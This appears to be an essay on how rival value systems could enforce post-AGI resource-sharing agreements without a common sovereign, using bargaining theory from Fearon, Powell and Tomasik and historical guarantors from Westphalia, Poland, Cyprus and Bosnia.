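# Enforcing agreements among rival value systems without a common sovereign after transformative AI

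## Why rivals with no ruler above them struggle to keep a bargain

People who disagree about religion, morals or how the world should be used have often settled their disputes by dividing what they both wanted. Each community takes its own valley or a fixed share of the public offices, or both write down the rights that each will keep. Similar agreements could one day cover far more, because transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did) may bring enormous new resources within reach. The groups that reach them will probably disagree about what they are for, and a lasting division would let each group pursue its own aims with its share.

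The parties to such an agreement could be states, movements, or AI systems acting for either. Each has a value system, meaning a set of aims and moral or religious commitments that it wants the world to reflect. The agreement has to work even if those value systems never become more alike.

Two firms in one country can rely on a contract because courts and police can enforce it. Rival value systems may have no common sovereign, meaning no authority above them all that can make and enforce rules for them without their continuing consent. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a promise gives no security unless some power is ready to make people keep it. His remedy was to set up a sovereign. Rivals who refuse to submit to one must find another remedy or go without an agreement that both may badly want.

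### What the rivals stand to gain

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues for compromising with people whose values one rejects. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, racing animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in nature even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side first builds artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) imposes its values on the whole future. Victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0. The sides are equally strong, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each.

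The welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals do not depend on. They would also keep some specimens of everything, and add robots and simulated animals that feel no pain. Tomasik supposes that each side would rate this outcome at about 60, which is better than an expected 50 because it is both higher and certain.

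Tomasik stipulates the figure of 60. It is plausible because the two sides care about different things to different degrees, so each can give up what it values least. A group that benefits less from each additional unit of resources also gains from the certainty of a split. Tomasik concedes that two risk-neutral groups with wholly exclusive aims get neither gain, so they have no reason to prefer a split to a lottery at the same odds. Some values even favour the lottery. If the worth of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, an even chance of all the matter M is worth M²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks agents with such values are rare.

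The similarity of two rivals' values is also a poor guide to how much they can gain from a bargain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two believers who agree that worship matters most but disagree about the deity. They have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because the believers want the same resources for incompatible uses.

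The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. Tomasik considers a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, and gets payoffs of roughly 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the terms reflect the odds at the time of signing, and those odds can change.

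### Why wanting a deal is not enough

Political scientists have studied this difficulty mostly through war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the premise that war is costly, so some division agreed beforehand should leave both sides better off. In his example, two players dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. In general, if side A would win with probability p and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. Risk aversion widens this range.

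Fearon gives two reasons why sensible leaders sometimes fail to reach a deal that would avoid a fight. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has an incentive to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to a fight but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

In his starkest case, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise to hold his fire. Repeated dealings do not help, because a man who trusts wrongly may be killed before he can retaliate.

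States face the same trouble when attacking first greatly improves their odds of winning. If whoever strikes first in the $100 quarrel wins 75% of the time, striking first is worth $55 to either side. No split of $100 gives both sides $55, so one will always prefer to attack. More generally, Fearon's condition is that no peaceful division can hold by itself once the difference in a side's odds between striking first and being struck first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attack, he finds none who reasoned that one side would always want to strike whatever the diplomats arranged. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to narrow the range of workable deals and make other causes of war harder to contain.

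Slower shifts of power matter more in Fearon's account. A rising state can promise to be moderate later, but once it is stronger it will have every reason to demand more. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it still can, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans in return for being left to grow, but everyone could see that nobody could hold a stronger Russia to its word. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it produced the First World War by itself.

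Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism underneath these cases. Picture a side that is weak now and will be strong soon. To buy off its rival it can hand over everything there is to divide today, plus whatever part of the future it will not later be able to seize back. If that package is worth less than what the rival can lock in by fighting now, the rival fights. Powell writes the condition as

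δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining side could each secure by fighting, B is the total value of everything to be divided from now on, and δ is the weight that the parties give to the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the part of the total that neither could get by force. Bargains fail when power shifts by more than the surplus in a single period.

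Powell's condition implies that, for very patient parties facing a single permanent shift in power, a smaller shift can break a bargain when war would be less destructive. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a swing of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to make the declining side fight. If war would destroy only a twentieth, a swing of just over 5 points is enough.

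In this model, each side knows the other's strength and aims perfectly, and they still fight, so better intelligence or forecasting would not save the deal. Powell thinks this fits long civil wars, where fighters usually have an accurate picture of each other after a few years but keep fighting.

He also argues that conflicts between value systems are not special just because a holy city or a throne cannot be divided. Two sides that would each have an even chance of winning a war over such a prize should both prefer to toss a coin for it, since that gives them the same odds without the war. They do not toss it because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem. I do not think this disposes of sacred values entirely, since some believers would regard the coin toss itself as a desecration, but a good part of the difficulty lies in the lack of anyone who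 can hold the loser to the result rather than in the nature of the prize.

### What an enforcer does

An enforcer is a body that can punish a breach by force or by taking away resources. As an enforcer, the gunslingers' sheriff has to notice when one man is creeping up on the other, decide whether a shooting was murder or self-defence, and then arrest the guilty man, who is armed.

Different bodies can detect violations, judge them and punish them, but doing one of these jobs well is of little use if nobody does the others. Inspectors may find a hidden factory but have no say over whether it violates the treaty. In Powell's comparison, binding arbitration saves both parties to a contract dispute the cost of going to court, but it offers little if the loser can ignore the ruling. An army without good evidence or a trusted judgement may punish the wrong side, and the side it attacks will call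 the punishment a breach.

Rivals who know all the facts can still disagree about whether a bargain has been kept. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists and welfarists would have to decide whether a painless simulation of a wolf pack counts as preserved wildlife, and the answer depends on the values that divide them.

The general condition for keeping an agreement is that the gain from a breach must not exceed the expected punishment plus the future benefits lost:

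G ≤ qP + F

Here G is the gain from the breach, P is the harm that punishment does to the offender, q is the chance of punishment, and F is the present value of the cooperation that the offender can expect to lose. The value of q depends on how reliably the enforcer detects breaches, judges them and acts on its judgements. If it detects four breaches in five, judges four in five of those correctly and acts on four in five of those judgements, it punishes only about half of all breaches. If F is zero, P would then have to be nearly twice G to deter a breach. Better detection also raises F, because partners can end cooperation only over breaches they notice. If F is large enough, the parties may not need an enforcer.

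The inequality must hold for every party at every stage, including stages that nobody foresaw at the signing. A decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one party to defeat or dominate all the others, removes both terms on the right because nobody can punish the winner and the winner no longer needs anyone's cooperation. While a party is seeking that advantage, the chance that its bid will fail still restrains it.

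### A worked example

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would fall back to 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

Suppose both powers value resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a base-10 scale, victory (10,000 units) scores 4 and defeat (1 unit) scores 0. The race scores 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both powers are therefore better off with any deal that guarantees each of them more than 100 units, and an even split would give each 5,000. Setting aside 100 units for each power leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

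A power that has agreed to an even split may want to break the deal if its odds of victory improve. Forethought calculates the odds at which a power would still accept an even split. The same calculation shows when a signatory would rather break the deal, provided that a breach simply restarts the race. Half the total scores log 5,000, or about 3.70, and a gamble with probability p of victory scores 4p. Breaking the deal becomes attractive once p exceeds 3.70 divided by 4, or about 92.5%. The threshold is so high because victory would raise the signatory's score by only 0.30, while defeat would lower it by 3.70.

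A power that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good, prefers to risk losing 4,999 units to gain 5,000 once its chance of winning reaches about 50%. At even odds it has almost no reason to sign an agreement, and the first research result that improves its odds gives it a reason to defect.

| Chance that a breach succeeds | Worth of the gamble to a logarithmic power | Worth of the gamble to a linear power | Guaranteed by the deal |
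|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 | 5,000 |

How much enforcement a deal needs therefore depends on the parties' values. When a breach has a 90% chance of succeeding, the logarithmic power keeps its word without enforcement, but the linear power does so only if it expects a penalty of about 4,000 units. An outside ally who promises to fight for the victim helps by lowering the chance that a breach succeeds. If that chance is 97%, the ally has to lower it to 92.5% to deter the logarithmic power and to 50% to deter the linear one.

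The 92.5% figure is only a rough guide because it depends on how badly the loser fares. If the loser could count on keeping 100 units instead of 1, the logarithmic power would break the deal at about 85%, because losing would be less costly. The figure also assumes that values stay fixed. In its 2025 essay, Forethought argues that very rich actors tend to spend additional wealth on whatever they tire of most slowly, and that reflection aided by superintelligent advisers may push more people towards linear values. A party could sign with a threshold of 92.5% and find, once it is rich, that its threshold has dropped towards 50%. Fearon's point about bluffing also applies, since a party that intends to defect when the odds turn in its favour has good reason to appear cautious while the signatories are deciding how strong enforcement must be.

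Waiting until the odds are clearer does not solve the problem. The surplus falls from 9,800 units at even odds to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance and 879 when it has 99%. At 99%, Forethought still finds deals that both sides would accept, but the leader demands at least 91% of everything. Forethought proves that, in this model, the expected surplus can only shrink as new information arrives, and concludes that the powers should sign early. But signing early also leaves the most time for the odds to drift past one side's threshold. The weaker side can foresee this, like the declining state in Fearon's model.

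### What transformative AI changes

Larger stakes affect parties differently. If the prize in the worked example were a billion units instead of 10,000, the logarithmic power's threshold would rise from 92.5% to nearly 97%, because doubling an already vast holding would matter even less to it. The linear power's threshold would stay at about 50%, and the damage from a war fought with today's resources would be small relative to the prize. Since that damage creates Fearon's range of acceptable bargains, a larger prize narrows the range for linear parties.

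Faster shifts of power are bad for almost any deal. Both Forethought papers consider an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and technology advances very quickly. Powell's condition compares the shift in power within one period with the surplus, where a period is roughly the time the parties need to notice a change and respond. If the odds move as much in months as they used to in decades, the parties will not have time to adjust arrangements as they once did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Detection may also become harder. Forethought warns that a power could secretly amass the key technologies for a breakaway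 with relative ease.

AI may also provide new ways to make promises credible. A power could hand some decisions to AI systems that carry out the terms even against their builders' interests. The parties might verify each other's compliance without exposing their secrets, or jointly build an enforcer that neither controls. According to Forethought's 2025 essay, superintelligence should make "iron-clad contracts" possible. The 2026 paper's author is less certain, being "more hopeful than not" that a great-power deal could hold, but fairly unsure. Tomasik had earlier observed that the mechanisms that maintain compromises exist in peaceful societies with courts and contracts, but are much harder to find in what he called the "wild west" of AI development.

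I think the hard part is inspection. A power that installs a treaty-keeping AI in its own forces won't reassure its rival until the rival can check that the system does what its builder claims. The rival would have to do this early in an intelligence explosion, with methods that nobody has yet tried on anything so important.

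## Settlements guaranteed by emperors and outside powers

Many past settlements between rival communities relied on a guarantor, an outside party that promises to protect the signatories or punish whoever breaks the agreement. An emperor filled this role in sixteenth-century Germany, and foreign kingdoms shared it after 1648. In Bosnia, a foreign force and a foreign diplomat still fill it. At least one guarantor, Russia in Poland, did that country more harm than any domestic quarrel had.

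### Germany from Augsburg to the Thirty Years War

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred princes, bishops and self-governing cities, known as its estates, under an elected emperor who could do little without them. After Lutheran princes had fought two wars against Emperor Charles V, the estates agreed on the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. Each lay ruler could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Cities where Catholics and Lutherans both already worshipped had to keep both faiths, but the peace gave Calvinists no rights.

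The emperor was a Catholic, so much depended on the courts. Princes and monasteries that had lost property detected the breach themselves and sued, either in the Imperial Chamber Court, which the estates helped to staff, or in the Aulic Council, whose judges the emperor chose. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)*, the Chamber Court could also step in when a lower court refused or delayed a judgment, so a prince could not avoid one by stopping his own judges from ruling. The Circles, regional groups of estates that raised troops together, were responsible for punishment, and an offender who ignored a verdict could expect his neighbours to send soldiers against him.

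This worked tolerably for a generation, but the two sides disputed parts of the text. One article, the ecclesiastical reservation, required a Catholic bishop who converted to give up his lands. The emperor's brother Ferdinand had inserted it on his own authority when the Protestants would not agree, and many of them never considered it binding. The two sides also disagreed over whether Protestant rulers could keep monasteries they had taken over since 1552. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne turned Protestant and tried to keep his state, which would have given Protestants four of the seven votes for the next emperor. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.

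The courts then lost the power to conclude religious cases. A commission of estates, with rotating seats, heard appeals against the Chamber Court's verdicts. In 1588 a seat was due to go to the archbishopric of Magdeburg. Catholics did not recognise its Lutheran administrator, and Emperor Rudolf II suspended the commission rather than admit him. A substitute committee took over the appeals, but the Palatinate and its allies walked out in 1601 because the committee seemed about to uphold verdicts ordering the return of four monasteries. Lawyers could still file suits, but the losing party could delay the verdict indefinitely by appealing.

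More cases went to the Aulic Council, which Protestants trusted less. In 1606 a crowd in the mainly Lutheran city of Donauwörth attacked a Catholic procession, and the Council outlawed the city. Under the Empire's rules, the Swabian Circle, whose leading prince was the Lutheran duke of Württemberg, should have carried out the punishment. Emperor Rudolf gave the task to the Catholic duke of Bavaria, who was from outside the Circle. The duke occupied Donauwörth, presented a bill for his expenses, kept the city as security for the debt and restored Catholic worship. A riot had taken place, and the Council could defend its judgment in law, but the duke profited from enforcing it.

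At the 1608 Diet (the assembly of the estates), the Protestants asked to have the Augsburg peace reconfirmed. The Catholics answered that the Protestants should first return all church property they had taken since 1552. The Palatine delegates led another walkout, and within about a year each side had an armed league.

Historians disagree about how directly this led to the Thirty Years War, which began in 1618 with a revolt in Bohemia against the Habsburgs. Older accounts describe a steady slide into war. Peter Wilson, in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), argues that the war was neither inevitable nor primarily about religion, and the Empire had indeed survived several sharp crises after 1608. Emperor Ferdinand II's conduct as enforcer is harder to defend once the war was going his way. In 1629 he issued the Edict of Restitution, which adopted the Catholic reading of Augsburg and ordered Protestants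 to return the church property they had taken since 1552. His armies were ready to carry it out. Even Lutheran princes who had stayed loyal to him now had reason to fear him, and Sweden invaded the following year.

### What the negotiators of 1648 changed

The Peace of Westphalia consisted mainly of two treaties, one with Sweden and one with France. The treaty with Sweden, as translated by German History in Documents and Images, confirms the Augsburg peace and revises the parts that had failed.

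The Peace of Westphalia's most useful repair to the Peace of Augsburg was to set a reference date. Whoever had held church property on 1 January 1624 could keep it, and congregations that had worshipped publicly at any time that year could continue to do so. The Protestants had wanted 1618, before their defeats, and the Catholics a date close to 1630, after their victories. The choice was arbitrary, but it meant judges no longer had to decide what Augsburg had meant, a question on which every judge's religion predicted his answer. Instead, they had to find out who had held a particular church on a particular day, which they could often establish from parish records or elderly witnesses.

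The 1624 date also reduced what a ruler could gain by converting, because he could no longer make his subjects' churches convert with him. Dissenters who had no right of worship in 1624 could still pray at home, attend services in a neighbouring territory and send their children to schools of their own faith. Four cities, including Augsburg, split their public offices equally. In the bishopric of Osnabrück, a Catholic bishop was to alternate with a prince of the Protestant house of Brunswick.

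The second repair concerned voting. Catholics had a majority in the Diet, so a simple vote could have undone everything. Under the treaty, whenever the estates divided into a Catholic and a Protestant party, only amicable agreement could settle the dispute, and this covered secular questions as well as religious ones. Each side met in its own caucus. (Vetoes of this kind can protect a minority without any outside help.)

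The guarantee required all the parties to defend every article against anyone, "without distinction of religion", so in principle the Catholic king of France owed protection to a Lutheran village. An injured party first had to seek a friendly settlement or a legal remedy. If three years passed without success, all the signatories had to come to its aid, and the Latin text refers to taking up arms. No estate could pursue its rights by force on its own. As signatories, France and Sweden became guarantors alongside the emperor and the estates. The negotiators also made the treaty permanent law of the Empire (Library of Congress, *The Peace of Westphalia*, 2017). It bound the courts, and nobody could plead the edict of 1629 against it.

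The emperor was the settlement's chief magistrate, but he secured a large exemption from it for himself. Protestants exiled from his hereditary lands could return home, but they had to live under the laws there, and the rule of 1624 protected few of them.

### Who kept the peace after 1648

The guarantors deserve little of the credit. France joined a league of German princes in 1658 to uphold the treaty, then spent much of the next forty years attacking the Empire. It seized Strasbourg in 1681 and devastated the Palatinate a few years later. When France gave back territory at the Peace of Ryswick in 1697, it insisted that Catholic worship stay wherever its occupation had introduced it, which created an exception to the rule of 1624 that France itself had guaranteed. By 1721, Sweden had lost most of its German lands and its standing as a great power. In 1757, France and Sweden cited the guarantee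 when they joined a war against Prussia that they had other reasons to fight.

A crisis in the Palatinate better shows how enforcement worked. In 1719 its Catholic elector took the nave of Heidelberg's main church from his Calvinist subjects and banned their catechism. The Protestant caucus at the Diet collected the complaints. Prussia, Hanover and Hesse-Kassel retaliated by closing Catholic churches in their own lands, although the treaty seemed to forbid such self-help. Emperor Charles VI was furious with the Protestants but also pressed the elector to back down. The elector returned the nave in 1720 and moved his court to Mannheim. Disputes over the Palatinate continued for years but did not lead to war.

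In Heidelberg, the Diet's caucus detected the breach, the fixed date made it easy to judge, and Protestant princes punished it by hurting the elector's fellow believers. The emperor's authority gave the elector a way to back down. Rulers also had to consider that a religious war might bring back foreign armies, such as those of France and Sweden. Nobody can say how much that possibility influenced them.

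Historians still disagree about the significance of the Westphalian settlement. German nationalists of the nineteenth century thought it had left the Empire helpless and open to French meddling. From the 1960s, Karl Otmar von Aretin and others argued that the Empire was a working legal order that protected small territories from large ones. Some recent historians regard the guarantee as an early form of internationally protected minority rights, because it gave foreign states legal grounds to intervene on behalf of a persecuted confession. The meaning of the guarantee also changed with the balance of power, and *The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia*, an article on the law of nations, follows these changes up to the late eighteenth century.

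After 1648, the religious settlement inside Germany held much better than peace between European states. The Empire's Catholic and Protestant estates never again fought each other as two religious blocs before the Empire ended in 1806. *Strategies for Peace* (2008), edited by Rittberger and Fischer, denies that 1648 began a period of stable peace and describes an endless alternation of "hot" war and "cold" peace, in a passage reprinted in Perlego's *Peace of Westphalia*. This is a fair description of relations between European states. France and Spain, for example, fought on until 1659.

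### Russia guarantees Poland, 1768

Poland-Lithuania had an elected king, a parliament in which one deputy could block all business, and a Catholic majority that had shut Protestant and Orthodox nobles out of most public offices. Catherine II of Russia took up the cause of these "dissidents" in the 1760s, though not mainly for religious reasons. Nikita Panin, who ran her foreign policy, told the ambassador in Warsaw in 1767 that the aim was to secure a reliable party for Russia, with a legal right to take part in Polish affairs.

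When parliament resisted, the ambassador had four of its leading members, two of them Catholic bishops, arrested and sent to Russia. With Russian troops around Warsaw, the rest gave way. The treaty of February 1768 restored the dissidents' political rights and created a mixed court for religious disputes. Under the treaty, Russia also guaranteed Poland's territory, its elected monarchy and the deputies' veto. This gave Russia the right to object to any reform that might have made Poland strong enough to do without a guarantor.

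Catholic nobles rebelled within days, in the name of faith and liberty. The revolt lasted four years and drew in the Ottoman Empire, which declared war on Russia. Prussia and Austria disliked Russia's gains in both wars, but neither chose to defend Poland. In August 1772, four and a half years after Russia had guaranteed Poland's borders, the three powers agreed on the first partition, which took nearly 30% of the country's land and about a third of its people.

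Few of the dissidents' gains lasted. In 1775 Russia let the Polish parliament bar them from the Senate again, a concession to Catholic opinion that carried little risk once Russian control was secure. When the Poles abolished the single deputy's veto in 1791, Catherine invaded to defend the old constitution, and two more partitions ended the Polish state by 1795.

In Poland, Russia alone decided what counted as a breach, judged it and supplied the army. Germany had courts, a Diet and several rival guarantors, none of which could act for long without the others noticing. Rivalry between great powers did not help the Poles, because Prussia and Austria could be satisfied with a share of Polish territory.

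### Cyprus and its three guarantors

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, Greek Cypriots made up nearly four-fifths of its people and Turkish Cypriots a little under a fifth. Many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition. The settlement ruled out both and provided for a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president with a veto over defence and foreign policy. It also reserved 30% of civil service posts for Turkish Cypriots. A Supreme Constitutional Court, with one judge from each community and a foreign presiding judge, would rule on disputes.

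Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed these arrangements in the Treaty of Guarantee. Its fourth article required them to consult each other about any breach. If they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone, "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" created by the treaty. The article does not mention force. Turkey has always maintained that it permits force, while the Greek Cypriots say that it does not, and that the United Nations Charter would override it if it did.

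The constitution broke down within about three years. The two communities quarrelled over taxes, a joint army and separate municipal councils. In April 1963 the Constitutional Court found both sides' measures on the councils unlawful, but the government did not carry out the ruling. The court's German president resigned in May. In November President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, several of which would have removed Turkish Cypriot safeguards, and fighting began in December. Turkish Cypriots left the government, some under threat, and about 25,000 fled to enclaves.

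British troops patrolled a ceasefire line in Nicosia, but the guarantors never restored the constitution. Greece sympathised with the Greek Cypriots and Turkey with the Turkish Cypriots, while Britain wanted someone else to take over the problem. A United Nations force arrived in March 1964 to keep the communities apart. When Turkey prepared to invade that June, US President Johnson warned its government that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded, and Turkey held back.

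Ten years later, in July 1974, one of the guarantors attacked the settlement. The military government in Athens backed a coup against Makarios and installed a supporter of union with Greece. The Turkish prime minister flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined, and Turkey landed troops on 20 July. Within days the new Cypriot leader and the government in Athens had both fallen, so Turkey could have claimed success on the treaty's terms. Instead it launched a second offensive in August and took more than a third of the island, and well over 150,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes. Turkish troops are still there, and the 1960 constitution has never been restored in its original form.

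A committee of the House of Commons concluded in 1976 that Britain had had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene in Cyprus. Its bases on the island were a short drive from the fighting. But Britain had no community of its own there, and intervening would have meant confronting the forces of one ally or both.

### Bosnia since Dayton

The Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people. The Dayton agreement that ended it kept Bosnia and Herzegovina as one state but divided it into the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and a Federation of Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim, and Croats. The agreement split the enforcer's jobs among different bodies. Around 60,000 troops under NATO command separated the armies and could use force against anyone who violated the military terms. NATO handed the mission to the European Union's Operation Althea in 2004, according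 to APP's *UNSC renews EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia & Herzegovina*. A civilian, the High Representative, had final authority to interpret the civilian terms but no authority over the soldiers.

The military half of Bosnia's Dayton agreement worked quickly, but nationalist parties blocked much of the civilian half. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that oversees the settlement, accepted that the High Representative could impose laws and dismiss officials. He could now settle questions that had paralysed the state, such as the choice of a flag and the introduction of car number plates that did not show where the driver lived. Imposed property laws helped many refugees recover their homes. In one day in 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials.

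Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), compared this with British rule in India. They complained that the High Representative answered to no Bosnian voter, that no court could check him, and that local politicians could leave unpopular decisions to him. Republika Srpska's government now makes a related complaint for its own purposes. In an October 2026 report to the Security Council, summarised in Mondo's *SB UN o BiH*, it demanded the annulment of every law that High Representatives had imposed without a legislature's consent.

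The conflict between the two became acute under Christian Schmidt, a German politician who took the post in 2021. In early 2025 a court convicted Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, of defying Schmidt's decisions. Republika Srpska's parliament responded with laws that barred state courts and police from its territory, and the European force brought in reserves. By late that year the authorities had withdrawn only some of the laws, as Denmark's ambassador pointed out in a debate that Just Security covered. Voters were about to choose Dodik's successor.

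The guarantors then disagreed about the future of the High Representative's office. Schmidt announced in May 2026 that he would leave, citing "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington, according to BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026). The United States wanted to keep the post but have its next holder pass power to Bosnian institutions, while Russia wanted the office closed immediately. In a statement in Karadza (2026), *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*, the office said its work remained essential because Bosnia had still not carried out key reforms.

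The United States backed an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, to succeed Christian Schmidt as High Representative. Spahic (2026), in *Europe and US clash over name*, reported that a two-day meeting in June ended without a choice. Rathfelder (2026), in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*, reported that France, Germany and Britain had rejected Zanardi Landi and that the United States was threatening consequences. The United States in turn rejected the Europeans' French candidate. Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative on 1 July. A deadline of 14 July passed, and Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reported that there was still no agreement by 1 December.

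Crishock said after that meeting that he held the full mandate until the board agreed on a High Representative. Republika Srpska's parliament was demanding that the foreign judges leave Bosnia's Constitutional Court. In N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*, he replies that the judges' seats are based on the constitution and urges Republika Srpska to fill its own vacant seats. His office's autumn report to the Security Council warned that obstruction and parallel institutions in Republika Srpska were strengthening a drift towards de facto secession, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*.

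Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia* (2026) reports that the Council voted unanimously on 30 October 2026 to renew the force's mandate for twelve months. Russia voted in favor while questioning the High Representative's existence. The outside powers thus agree on a military force for Bosnia but not on who should judge disputes over the settlement. Šajinović (2026), in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći*, argues that any new High Representative will have no real power without the guarantors' joint support. The force is also vulnerable, because any permanent member of the Council could veto its renewal next autumn.

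### How guarantors fail

A partisan guarantor punishes one side's breaches and overlooks the other's, as Rudolf II did at Donauwörth and Greece and Turkey each did in Cyprus. The favoured side can then cheat with little risk, and the other side has less reason to comply because it expects to be punished even if it does. Such a guarantor does more harm as it gains power. Ferdinand II was most dangerous to the Augsburg peace when his armies were winning.

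Other guarantors fail to act when a signatory needs them. Britain did not intervene in Cyprus in 1974, although it already had troops on the island. The Westphalian guarantee included a three-year delay, sensibly, because hasty intervention had helped to spread the Thirty Years' War. But a small territory could disappear in that time. A delay is safe only if the victim can survive it and the others can reverse the damage afterwards, and both conditions might fail after an intelligence explosion.

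The worst failure is when a guarantor becomes the ruler. Russia used its rights in Poland to keep the country weak and then annexed part of it, and Turkey has kept its army in northern Cyprus. The High Representative in Bosnia has taken no territory and has mostly used his powers to hold the state together, but he too went from interpreting an agreement to writing laws, because the parties would not carry it out themselves.

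A guarantee can hardly avoid all of these problems at once. Intervention is expensive, so a state rarely intervenes unless it cares who wins. Turkey intervened in Cyprus to protect the Turkish Cypriot community, and for the same reason it did not stop at restoring the constitution. Britain was closer to impartial and stayed in its bases. Sharing the guarantee among several powers does not help if they are all predatory. Otherwise it makes a takeover less likely, but the powers must agree before anything happens, as the empty post in Sarajevo shows.

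### Did the guarantees matter?

A sceptic could argue that guarantors matter little, because rivals sign a settlement when they are exhausted or when neither can win, and those conditions, not the guarantee, keep the peace afterwards. If so, rivals with no common sovereign after transformative AI would lose little by having no guarantor, provided that neither could win.

Westphalia fits this account quite well. Most estimates put Germany's losses in the Thirty Years War at 15% to 35% of its population, and by 1648 no side could realistically expect total victory. The peace also survived invasions by its guarantors. Bosnia offers some support too, because the war did not resume even as the foreign force there shrank from 60,000 to well under 1,000 by the early 2010s.

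Exhaustion, though, explains less as time passes. Nobody in the Heidelberg dispute of 1719 had fought in the Thirty Years War. The Augsburg settlement followed much shorter wars and still kept Germany from general war for 63 years. Its breakdown came after its courts had stopped working, although Calvinism and a Catholic revival were also upsetting the balance in those decades, and the case alone cannot separate the causes. (Statistics on many civil wars can do this somewhat better.)

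A balance of power is a more serious rival explanation, but a guarantor is often part of the balance. Turkish Cypriots alone could not have matched the Greek Cypriots, and fear of Turkey was their main protection between 1964 and 1974. In Bosnia, NATO air strikes helped produce the 1995 military stalemate that NATO troops then policed.

A balance of power also explains the absence of war better than it explains what each side kept. Two evenly matched blocs may avoid war while each quietly closes churches of the other's faith in its own territory. In Germany, a small congregation could use the 1624 reference date to prove its claim in court, and it had allies in the Protestant princes, who might act on that proof. Bosnia has had no war since 1995, but the state its communities agreed to share has needed outside intervention almost from the start.

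## What civil-war data show about outside guarantors

Civil wars are numerous enough to provide a better test of whether outside guarantors keep the peace than a handful of famous settlements can. Some ended in a deal with a guarantor and others in a deal without one, so researchers can compare what happened next. The parties also have no common sovereign during the war, because the government that used to enforce the rules is now one of the combatants.

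### Why civil wars rarely end in a deal

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, examined why 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended at the bargaining table but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter doubted other scholars' suggestions that civil wars are about things nobody can divide or that the hatred runs too deep for compromise, because the enemies so often came close to a deal. The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, and in all but one of those they drafted at least a ceasefire. More than half of the 17 still ended in outright victory for one side.

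Her explanation starts from the fact that a country can have only one army. To end a civil war by agreement, both sides have to disband or merge their forces and give up the regions they hold. States that make peace can withdraw behind a border and remain about as able to fight if the other side cheats. The parties to a civil war must go through a period when they have given up their weapons but no impartial police force yet exists to protect them. Whoever waits for the other side to disarm and then attacks can win everything. Fearon's gunslingers face the same commitment problem, except that here both sides must also disarm.

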